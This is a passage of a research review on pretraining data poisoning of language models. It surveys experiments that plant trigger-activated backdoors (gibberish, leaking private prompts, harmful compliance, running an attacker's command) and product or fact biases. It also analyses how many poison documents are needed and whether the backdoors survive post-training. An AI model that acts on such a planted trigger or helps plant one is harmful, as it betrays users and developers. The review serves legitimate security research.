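# How pretraining poisoning is studied on small budgets, and what the results say about frontier models

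## What is pretraining poisoning, and why is it tested on substitutes?

Pretraining poisoning is an attack on a language model through its training data. An attacker plants text where the model's developers will collect it, and the finished model then behaves in a way the developers did not intend. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

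Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection, much of it from the public web. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. This usually combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, with preference training such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Developers of the strongest models also use a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well.

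Researchers worry about the pretraining stage because the data is so hard to check. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often check post-training data by hand, but pretraining datasets are too large to verify and anyone can edit Wikipedia or post on Reddit. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could in practice tamper with the web-scale datasets that developers train on. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia (cited in Zhang and colleagues), which is in virtually every pretraining mixture.

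### Poison, triggers and measurement

A poison document is a text that an attacker places in the training data to change the model's behaviour. Many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Ordinary testing is likely to miss a backdoor because the model acts normally without the trigger. Three of the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues planted were backdoors: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. The fourth behaviour was a general bias towards one product or one false fact, which could affect any user who asked about the subject.

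Researchers measure poison either by the poison count, which is the absolute number of poison documents, or by the poison rate, which is the share of training tokens that come from them. If an attacker gets 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each into a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rate is 0.001%. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the same documents would give a rate a hundred times lower, and the attacker would need 100,000 documents to keep it at 0.001%. Larger datasets therefore protect a model by diluting the poison if success depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the count. Zhang and colleagues set a budget as a rate, mostly 0.1%, which is equal to a billion tokens in every trillion.

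The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. It means little without a clean baseline, a model trained the same way without poison, because unpoisoned models also sometimes produce gibberish or harmful answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) also checks the backdoor's precision by measuring how often the model behaves normally when the input has no trigger, and when it contains a similar-looking string that is not the trigger. Some experiments instead report pass@k, the share of test prompts on which the behaviour appears at least once in k attempts. The choice matters a good deal for weak backdoors, because a behaviour that appears on 5% of independent attempts has a pass@10 of about 40%.

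For gibberish, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. To compute it, take the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of those probabilities, reverse the sign, and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%, and a perplexity of 100 means that it gave them a geometric average probability of about 1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that pretraining reduces, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence* when he uses them to track progress at the company.

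The poisoning papers use perplexity in different ways. Zhang and colleagues have a separate model score each response, count any response with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish, and report the share of responses that are gibberish. Souly and colleagues report how much the average perplexity rises when they append the trigger, and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. One result is a percentage and the other is a difference of averages, so they can't be compared directly.

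The planted behaviour is often a substitute too, and gibberish is a convenient one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was a partner in the Souly experiments, explains that researchers can test for gibberish directly on a model fresh from pretraining, while a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training on coding. Anthropic adds that earlier work found such behaviours harder to plant than gibberish.

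### How a training run proceeds

Training happens in steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a batch of two million tokens, a poison document of 1,000 tokens is one part in 2,000, and the rest of the batch can outweigh its effect on that step. The learning rate scales the shift. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start and then lower it over the rest of the run, so the same poison document can shift the parameters by different amounts depending on when it appears.

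Developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. If they also save the optimiser state (the running averages that the training program uses to decide each change to the model's weights), anyone with these files, the code and the data can resume training from that point. Few developers publish all of this, but the makers of Pythia, an open family of models, did. Souly and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model for part of their work because full pretraining runs cost too much.

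### What a full-scale test would cost

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, computing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule ignores some details of model design, but it is accurate enough to compare runs that differ by factors of thousands.

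Researchers use another rule of thumb to choose the number of tokens, which is about 20 per parameter for a "Chinchilla-optimal" run. The ratio comes from a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Together, the two rules give 120 × parameters² operations, so a model twice the size needs four times as much compute. The largest published poisoning run, a 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, comes to 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²² operations.

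At the other end of the scale, most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new capability records, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The table shows how many runs of each size would fit into 10²⁶ operations.

| Run | Source | Operations | Runs that fit into 10²⁶ |
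|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | Souly and colleagues | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 million |
| 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Zhang and colleagues | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 24,000 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | Souly and colleagues | 2.0 × 10²² | 4,900 |
| All 72 models in the main experiment | Souly and colleagues | 2.5 × 10²³ | 400 |

A frontier run, the pretraining of one of the most capable current models, can therefore be up to about 5,000 times larger than the largest poisoning run. A single data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about nineteen months to train the 13-billion-parameter model and nearly 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

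The figure of 5,000 could be too high or too low. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's number includes post-training, so the pretraining part is smaller. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more, and works through a case in which one of them used 3 × 10²⁶, which would make the ratio about 15,000.

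The gap in data is much narrower than the gap in operations, and data matters more for poisoning. A Chinchilla-optimal run of 10²⁶ operations would have about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, roughly 70 times the tokens of the largest poisoning run. At 60 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Nesov thinks plausible for some Claude models, a run of the same compute would have about 530 billion parameters and 32 trillion tokens, or 120 times the tokens of that poisoning run. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic does not publish the sizes, but they suggest that trends measured on small models have to be extrapolated across roughly a hundredfold increase in data. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the modest compute, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and a model built with those newer methods may also respond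 to poison differently from a small model built with older ones.

One run would not settle much. An experiment has to vary the amount of poison and the amount of clean data, and it has to repeat each setting because two runs that differ only in their random starting point can give different results. The main experiment of Souly and colleagues ran 24 settings three times each, which produced the 72 models. Testing only its three poison counts, three times each, at 10²⁶ operations per run would take nine frontier runs. A laboratory that deliberately poisoned a frontier run would also struggle to sell the resulting model.

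Zhang and colleagues report that before their work, poisoning research on large models was limited to post-training data because pretraining was too expensive. In the best-known example, the "sleeper agents" study, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained model on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may approximate poisoned pretraining, but they doubt that a real attacker would have access at that stage. They also compromised, training models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset. They judged the loss in general ability small enough for these models to stand in for fully trained ones.

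### The four links

A claim that poisoned web text could plant a behaviour in a frontier model has to hold at four points.

Poisoned text has to get into the training data. Before training, developers collect, filter and deduplicate text from the web, and some also have a language model rewrite it. Anthropic argues that attackers have been limited mainly by access to data that will end up in a training set, and less by the exact number of documents.

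The model has to learn the behaviour from a few documents scattered among trillions of tokens. If dilution has any effect, it is at this learning stage.

**Persistence through pretraining.** The behaviour has to survive any clean training that follows the poison. In a real run, the poison is likely to be spread through the data, so the model both learns and forgets the behaviour throughout training. How strongly the finished model shows it depends on the balance between the two.

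The poisoned behaviour has to persist through SFT, preference training and RL, none of which the attacker controls. This is a severe test for frontier models, because post-training can evidently change them a great deal. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. However, post-training does not necessarily remove a backdoor, since clean training that never includes the trigger does not directly train the model to stop responding to it.

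The chance that an attack works is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier ones held. If four links each have a 50% chance, the attack has about a 6% chance of working. The overall risk can therefore be low even when experiments show a striking result on one link, and a single unlikely link limits the whole attack.

Each substitute design covers part of this chain. Training small models from scratch on poisoned data tests learning and persistence through pretraining, and also persistence through post-training when researchers add that stage. Continued pretraining, which resumes a run from a checkpoint with poison added, tests learning in a larger or more mature model, but it tests persistence only for as many clean steps as the budget allows. Inserting the poison at chosen moments tests how timing affects learning and persistence through pretraining. Planting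 a harmless behaviour in a run that a developer is paying for anyway tests both at that run's full scale. Shortened post-training tests persistence through a milder version of the post-training that a commercial model goes through.

None of these designs tests whether planted text would be included in the training data, because the researchers put the poison there themselves. The chance of inclusion has to be estimated separately, from how much planted text survives filtering, deduplication and rewriting.

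## What do small models trained from scratch on poisoned data show?

Training a small model from scratch reproduces more of a frontier run than the other affordable substitutes do. The poison goes through a whole pretraining run, and researchers can compare the poisoned model with a clean one trained the same way. Zhang and colleagues did this first, in a paper released in October 2024 and published at ICLR 2025. Later researchers copied much of their design, including a choice about data that makes the results hard to compare across model sizes.

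### The first study

Zhang and colleagues trained models based on OLMo, a family of open models with public code and data. They used OLMo's own designs for 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and changed the number and width of the layers to make versions with 604 million, 2 billion and 4 billion. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, the OLMo dataset, with OLMo's learning-rate schedule shortened to fit. This let each model complete the whole schedule instead of stopping a twentieth of the way through.

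Zhang and colleagues scattered the poison documents at random positions in the data. They assumed an attacker who can add up to a fixed amount of text, but cannot choose when the model sees it and knows nothing about the model's design or post-training. The poison documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Each assistant model uses its own template to mark the turns of a conversation, and an attacker who knows nothing about post-training would not know which template to imitate. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the templates of five existing models and avoided OLMo's, so a planted behaviour had to carry over to a format that no poison document contained.

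Post-training broadly followed the recipe for Meta's Llama 3 models. SFT and then DPO used the same two datasets, one of helpful conversations and one of safe answers. The researchers first ran a classifier over the safety data, because some of the answers labelled as preferred were unsafe.

The researchers trained a separate model for each planted behaviour at each size. The 105 checkpoints they planned to release cover seven poison settings, five sizes and three stages of training, so there is only one pretraining run per setting and size.

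### Four behaviours and their scores

For the gibberish backdoor, the poison documents showed an assistant answering a message containing the trigger with random characters. The characters differed in every document, so the model could not memorise one reply. The researchers tested the backdoor by appending the trigger to instructions that were not in the poison and measuring the share of replies whose perplexity exceeded the threshold of 100.

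The second backdoor made the assistant repeat the user's message word for word, which an attacker could use to steal a company's private instructions to its chatbot. Each reply was scored by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the reply, then dividing its length by the length of the prompt. If 80 tokens of a 100-token prompt come back in order, the score is 80%. Because an attacker can ask more than once, Zhang and colleagues took the best score from up to ten replies. They compared the result with a demanding baseline, the score of clean models given a handwritten prompt meant to extract the same text.

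For harmful compliance, the poisoned data paired harmful requests and the trigger with unsafe answers. The test used JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the score was the share of replies that a safety classifier labeled unsafe.

The fourth behaviour, biased comparison, needed no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. For each pair they generated 50 questions, each with one answer favouring either side. They put 40 of the questions into the poison with the answer that favoured the target, and kept ten for testing. In the factual pairs the target was always the wrong answer. The attack succeeds on a test question if

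p(answer favouring the target | question) > p(answer favouring the alternative | question)

This test works even on a model that cannot hold a conversation, because the model does not have to write anything. It is also very sensitive. An answer with a probability of two in a million ranks above one at one in a million, although a user would be unlikely to see either. A score of 70% therefore means that the model gives the target the higher probability on 70% of questions, not that it would recommend the target 70% of the time.

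### Results at a poison rate of 0.1%

When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the gibberish backdoor persisted through SFT and DPO almost unchanged, and models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. When prompts lacked the trigger, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the poisoned models' replies from clean models' replies by perplexity.

The success of the prompt-repeating attack depended more on model size. At 604 million parameters, the handwritten prompt extracted more from a clean model than the trigger did from a poisoned one. Above 1 billion parameters, the poisoned models leaked more, and the gap widened as the attacker took more samples. The biased comparisons also persisted, for both products and facts. Only the attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed, as poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

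All of these results were measured after post-training. Zhang and colleagues give only sample outputs for the models before post-training, since the behaviours are conversational. The samples show that the 7-billion-parameter models had already learned a good deal. One repeated a 50-token prompt exactly, and another argued for the favoured brand of printer. But the samples don't show how often each behaviour occurred, so we can't work out how much of it post-training removed.

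Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, supplied the missing comparison for one behaviour by measuring probabilities before and after SFT. They reused three of the product pairs and tested models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the pretrained models preferred the target 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After SFT the gap was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest. Each product pair had only 20 test questions, so differences of one to three points are too small to support firm conclusions, but the overall drop is large. A bias that "persists" in Zhang's sense, meaning it is measurable after post-training, may therefore have lost most of its strength.

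### How little poison is enough for gibberish?

Zhang and colleagues had the budget to vary the poison rate for only one behaviour, so they chose gibberish, the most potent. They trained all five model sizes at rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%, which ranged from 100 million poison tokens down to 100,000. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. It was still clearly effective at 0.001% after SFT and DPO, and they concluded that this was the lowest effective rate.

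The tested poisoning rates are ten times apart, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.0001% and 0.001%, or between 100,000 and a million poison tokens. Every corpus was the same size, so the sweep cannot show whether the threshold is a rate or a fixed number of tokens. Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor that produces gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters using 250 documents, which contained 420,000 tokens and so fall within the same range.

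### Why did harmful compliance fail?

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor, in contrast to the sleeper agents study, where the backdoors mostly survived it. In the conference version, they wrote that SFT and DPO were not the reason the backdoor failed. The models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, because it requires answering harmful requests coherently, which they had not learned to do.

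The later explanation fits the evidence better. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models behaved very differently from clean ones, but they often produced disconnected phrases. They had evidently learned that the trigger called for something unusual but lacked the skill to do it, whereas gibberish and word-for-word repetition take much less skill.

The 7-billion-parameter model also did worse on benchmarks than the official OLMo model of the same size, averaging 51% against 63% over eight standard tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly offer four answers, it scored 25%, about what guessing would give, while the official model scored 37%. Such models seem to be fair stand-ins for fully trained ones when the behaviour being studied is producing gibberish, but much less so when it depends on writing sensible answers.

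More capable models can hold such a backdoor. Souly and colleagues successfully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger followed the request. That model is barely larger than Zhang's largest, but Meta pretrained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Zhang's models saw. Network size was therefore probably not the obstacle for Zhang's models. Because Souly and colleagues concentrated the poison in fine-tuning, their result does not settle whether a well-trained model would pick up the behaviour from documents scattered through pretraining.

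The way the researchers wrote the poison may also have contributed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a different behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's command, and wrote the documents in two ways. At the same poison rate, the better version succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in their largest model, while documents that imitated conversations, as Zhang's had, succeeded on 3.2% (both pass@32). A failed attack therefore shows only that one kind of poison failed, and a determined attacker would try others.

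Finally, a null result is less secure when each setting has only one run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes 150 safety-trained models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data mixtures with several random seeds each. The researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. Changing only the pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. These correlations reflect which prompts break a model, not how many do, so they don't overturn Zhang's finding. But with only one poisoned run and one clean run, differences between seeds could easily hide a modest effect of the poison.

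The failure is therefore weak evidence about safety training, since the models never learned a working backdoor for it to remove. It isn't reassuring about frontier models either, because they answer requests coherently and would not face the same obstacle. Zhang also suggests that harmful compliance may simply need a higher poison rate. That remains possible, but this experiment cannot show whether the models had too little poisoned data or too little ability.

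### Choosing a behaviour to measure

Souly and colleagues explain in an appendix that a backdoor would have been hard to measure even in a capable model. A pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse, so it normally continues a harmful request with harmful text. If a clean pretrained model did this for 80 of 100 requests, a model that had learned nothing from the poison would also score 80, and a perfect backdoor could raise the score only to 100. The backdoor becomes visible only after safety training has brought the rate of harmful responses without the trigger close to zero.

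To study harmful compliance, a researcher therefore has to finish every pretraining run and put each model through SFT and safety training before measuring anything. Souly and colleagues wanted to track how the backdoor develops during pretraining, which is not feasible this way. They distinguished planted behaviours that are normal for the model at the time of poisoning, such as producing harmful text before safety training, from behaviours that are abnormal at every stage, which a test during pretraining can detect.

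Gibberish is an abnormal kind of output, which is why the researchers used it for their largest experiments. For a second set, they chose a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, because anyone can check objectively whether a text has changed language and the score hardly depends on how capable the model is. On a harmfulness test, by contrast, a more capable model may score higher because it writes better answers. They also thought the language switch was a more demanding test than gibberish, because the model has to keep writing sensible text, while most of the backdoors they surveyed make its output collapse.

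This convenience has drawbacks. A chatbot that suddenly produces noise or German alarms its user at once, so few attackers would want either behaviour, apart from those trying to stop a model from using certain material. More importantly, easy behaviours may need less poison than dangerous ones. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments on a model with 4 billion parameters, lowering the poison rate for a rare-trigger backdoor from 0.1% to 0.01% cut its success from 20.0% of prompts to 0.8%. Zhang's gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at both rates. The comparison is rough, because the studies differ in data, post-training and scoring, and the agent study ran each lower rate only once. It still suggests that a threshold measured on gibberish is closer to the least poison an attacker could need than to the amount a useful attack would need.

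Testing straight after pretraining can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found low success at that point because their models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. After SFT taught them the format, one backdoor appeared on 92.0% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model and remained after the later stages of post-training. That backdoor used the better-written poison and a trigger that occurs naturally in user requests.

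Their study also shows that a realistic attack can be measured cleanly. The planted command is a fixed string, so a program can search for it, and clean models never produced it on any test prompt. However, every model needs post-training before the test, and a fixed string is the simplest kind of harmful action. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as a coding assistant that writes a different subtle flaw into each program, and experiments with gibberish or a fixed command provide little evidence about that case.

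### The same data for every model size

Zhang's design also makes it hard to extrapolate to larger models. All five sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the Chinchilla-optimal 20 | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 604 million | 166 | 8.3 | 47% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 5.0 | 49% |
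| 2 billion | 50 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 1.3 | 50% |
| 7 billion | 14 | 0.7 | 51% |

One consequence, shown in the last column, is that nearly twelve times as many parameters raised benchmark scores by only four points, whereas the official 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scores seven points above the official 1-billion one. Zhang's five models are almost equally capable, so the study provides little evidence about whether more capable models are easier to poison. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison into repeating their prompts. They saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours, and note that this may be because the models were not fully trained.

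No design escapes this difficulty completely, as a simple identity shows:

poison tokens = poison rate × tokens per parameter × parameters

If the number of parameters rises tenfold, at least one of the other three quantities must also change. The published studies differ in which ones change.

| Study | Model sizes | Held constant | Changes along with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Poison rate, poison tokens | Tokens per parameter fall from 166 to 14 |
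| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Poison rate, poison tokens | Tokens per parameter fall from 167 to 25 |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Poison rate, tokens per parameter | Poison tokens rise 20-fold |
| Souly and colleagues, main series | 600 million to 13 billion | Poison tokens, tokens per parameter | Poison rate falls 22-fold |

Hu and colleagues found the steepest increase with model size. After post-training, their agent backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% in the 4-billion model. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. All their models trained on at least the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, so none was undertrained as Zhang's largest was. But the smallest trained on almost seven times as many tokens per parameter as the largest, which could partly explain the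 trend.

Longer pretraining may make a planted behaviour easier for post-training to remove. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but up to 3% worse afterwards on a test of following instructions. In smaller models that they trained themselves, the same fine-tuning did more damage to general text prediction the longer pretraining had lasted. If a planted behaviour is as fragile as other things a model has learned, post-training would remove more of it from the small, heavily trained models. Vulnerability would then appear to grow with size even if size made no difference. This remains a conjecture about poison, because Springer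 and colleagues measured general abilities, mostly at far more tokens per parameter than any model in Zhang's study received. They also saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Undertraining would have the opposite effect on behaviours that take skill. Zhang's 7-billion-parameter model might have learned harmful compliance if it had been trained on more clean data. In that case, the fixed corpus hid a vulnerability that a properly trained model of that size would have.

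Fixing the number of tokens per parameter does not isolate the effect of model size on vulnerability either, because at a given poison rate larger models still see more poison. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the bias in their pretrained models grew from 3.0 points at 65 million parameters to 11.2 points at 1.3 billion. The largest model had also seen twenty times as many poison tokens as the smallest, roughly 520,000 against 26,000, and that alone might explain the rise.

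The effects of model size and corpus size can be separated by varying one at a time. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this for a related question, how well models memorise particular texts. The team trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised a text less well when trained on the larger corpus, even though the text appeared the same number of times. On 500 billion tokens, the larger model memorised more than the smaller one, and from fewer copies. Developers who scale up usually increase both model and corpus size, so these two effects oppose each other.

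The grid also includes two models with nearly the same amount of training per parameter. Wei and colleagues estimate that the small model on the small corpus had about 4.4 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the large model on the large corpus had 3.7 times. Such grids take a lot of compute. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Hubble model took about 2.4 × 10²² operations, slightly more than the largest published poisoning run. The Hubble results cannot replace a grid of poisoned models, because memorising a passage differs from learning to act on a trigger. Among the poisoning studies, Souly and colleagues came closest to such a grid. They trained models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half, all and double the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, with the same numbers of poison documents each time.

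## Does the number of poison documents matter, or their share of the data?

Souly and colleagues trained their partial grid as part of the largest published experiment on pretraining poisoning, which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities ran in 2025. Earlier researchers, including Zhang, had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. Under that assumption, larger runs are harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a run at any scale.

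### The 72 models

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on Chinchilla-optimal corpora. It also trained the two smaller sizes on corpora half and double that size, making eight combinations of model and corpus. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poison documents mixed in at random positions. This gives 24 settings, with three models trained in each, for a total of 72.

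The planted behaviour was Zhang's gibberish backdoor. Each poison document opened with a short excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue the openings of 300 texts with and without the trigger.

With 250 or 500 poison documents, the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, over four times the rise that counted as a success. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poison documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data those tokens made up.

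| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Share taken by 250 poison documents | One poison document per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% | 24 million tokens |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% | 96 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% | 80 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
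| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% | 320 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The models also learned at a similar pace when the researchers measured progress in poison documents instead of training steps. With 500 documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped for all the models throughout training. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the web offers more places to plant text while the attacker still needs about the same number of poison documents.

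### How constant is "near-constant"?

Because the three poison counts are far apart, the results only place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. The threshold could have risen up to 2.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest without turning any success into a failure, while the Chinchilla-optimal corpus grew 22-fold. Success and failure alone are therefore consistent with a requirement that grows with about the 0.3 power of the data. They do rule out a constant rate, because if the smallest model needed just over 100 documents, the largest would then have needed more than 2,100.

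That still doesn't show that clean data has no diluting effect, because model size and corpus size grew together. Suppose that the strength of a backdoor depends on the poison count N, the parameters P and the clean tokens D like this:

strength ∝ N × Pᵃ / Dᵇ

Here a measures how much more a larger model learns from the same poison, and b measures how much clean data dilutes it. In a Chinchilla-optimal series D is always 20 × P, so the strength varies as N × P^(a−b). Equal success at every size means that a and b are about equal. Both could be zero, meaning that dilution has no effect, or both could be one, meaning that larger models' greater sensitivity cancels the full effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

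Only the extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters vary the amount of clean data, by a factor of four, while holding the model fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents failed and 250 worked on 6 billion tokens, and 250 also worked on 24 billion. If only the rate mattered, the threshold on 24 billion tokens would have been between 400 and 1,000 documents. But these runs could miss a weaker dilution effect. For example, the requirement could have doubled from 110 documents to 220 as the corpus quadrupled.

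Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data much more in fine-tuning, where runs need little compute. When they planted the harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the number of poison examples. When they planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poison examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formulas they fitted to these results, the required number of poison examples grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. This is the cleanest evidence that the number matters rather than the share, since the model stays the same while its training data grows a hundredfold. However, these models had already finished pretraining, and a pretraining run would get through datasets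 of this size in seconds.

The number of poison examples needed depends on the learning rate. On 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In that setting, the change in learning rate had a larger effect than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

A from-scratch test over the full range of corpus sizes would take relatively little compute. Training the 600-million-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual rule of thumb, less than a twentieth of what the 13-billion-parameter model took. At 433 tokens per parameter, the model would be trained far more heavily than its size warrants, but the test would show directly whether 250 poison documents still work when diluted 22-fold, without a larger model to compensate.

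### Two trends that can cancel

Such a cancellation does happen in experiments on a related problem, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, inserting questions from seven benchmarks at random positions in the training data, up to 144 times each. They then measured how much better the models did on the leaked questions than on unseen ones.

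With the corpus fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question gave the smallest model an advantage of 5 percentage points and the largest an advantage of 20. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points when the corpus was twice the Chinchilla-optimal size, but one too small to distinguish from zero when the corpus was 15 times the optimal size.

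Then they scaled model size and clean data together, as Souly and colleagues did. With four copies, the advantage on leaked questions was 5.9 points at 124 million parameters, 11.0 at 350 million, 15.6 at 774 million and 15.6 at 1.6 billion. The fixed-size runs show that doubling the clean data makes a difference, though comparing only the two larger models could suggest that it doesn't. With 144 copies, the advantage fell from 54 points to 43 as size increased, mainly because every model scored nearly perfectly on the leaked questions while the larger ones did better on the unseen ones.

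In the Hubble grid, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the same texts less well in a 500-billion-token corpus than in a 100-billion-token one, which also suggests that share matters. The inserted texts, about 80 million tokens, made up 0.016% of the larger corpus and 0.08% of the smaller one. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data as a protection.

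This is the opposite of the advice that follows from Souly's result, even though the insertions were about equally sparse. A text that appears 256 times in 500 billion tokens turns up about once in every 2 billion, roughly as rarely as the poison in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Hubble's finding that memorisation weakens in the larger corpus doesn't prove that only the ratio counts. That would require five copies in the large corpus to have exactly the same effect as one copy in the small one.

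Differences in the amount of training data may explain part of the conflict. Souly's models received between half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Bordt and colleagues found that contamination had large effects at that optimum, and that a model could forget 144 repetitions once training on clean data went beyond about five times the optimum. Hubble's larger corpus was also well past the optimum for both of its models, at 22 times for the small one. Dilution with clean data might therefore weaken poisoning, but only slightly over the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

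### One rule in many documents, or one text many times

The model also has to learn different things in the two kinds of experiment. To recite a biography, it has to store dozens of specific details. Souly's poison documents all have different random endings, which the model doesn't need to store. It only has to learn one simple rule, that random text follows the trigger.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a rule to resist dilution. Imagine an ideal model that learns the exact frequencies in its training data, of which a share ε is poison. For any context, the probability it gives to a continuation is

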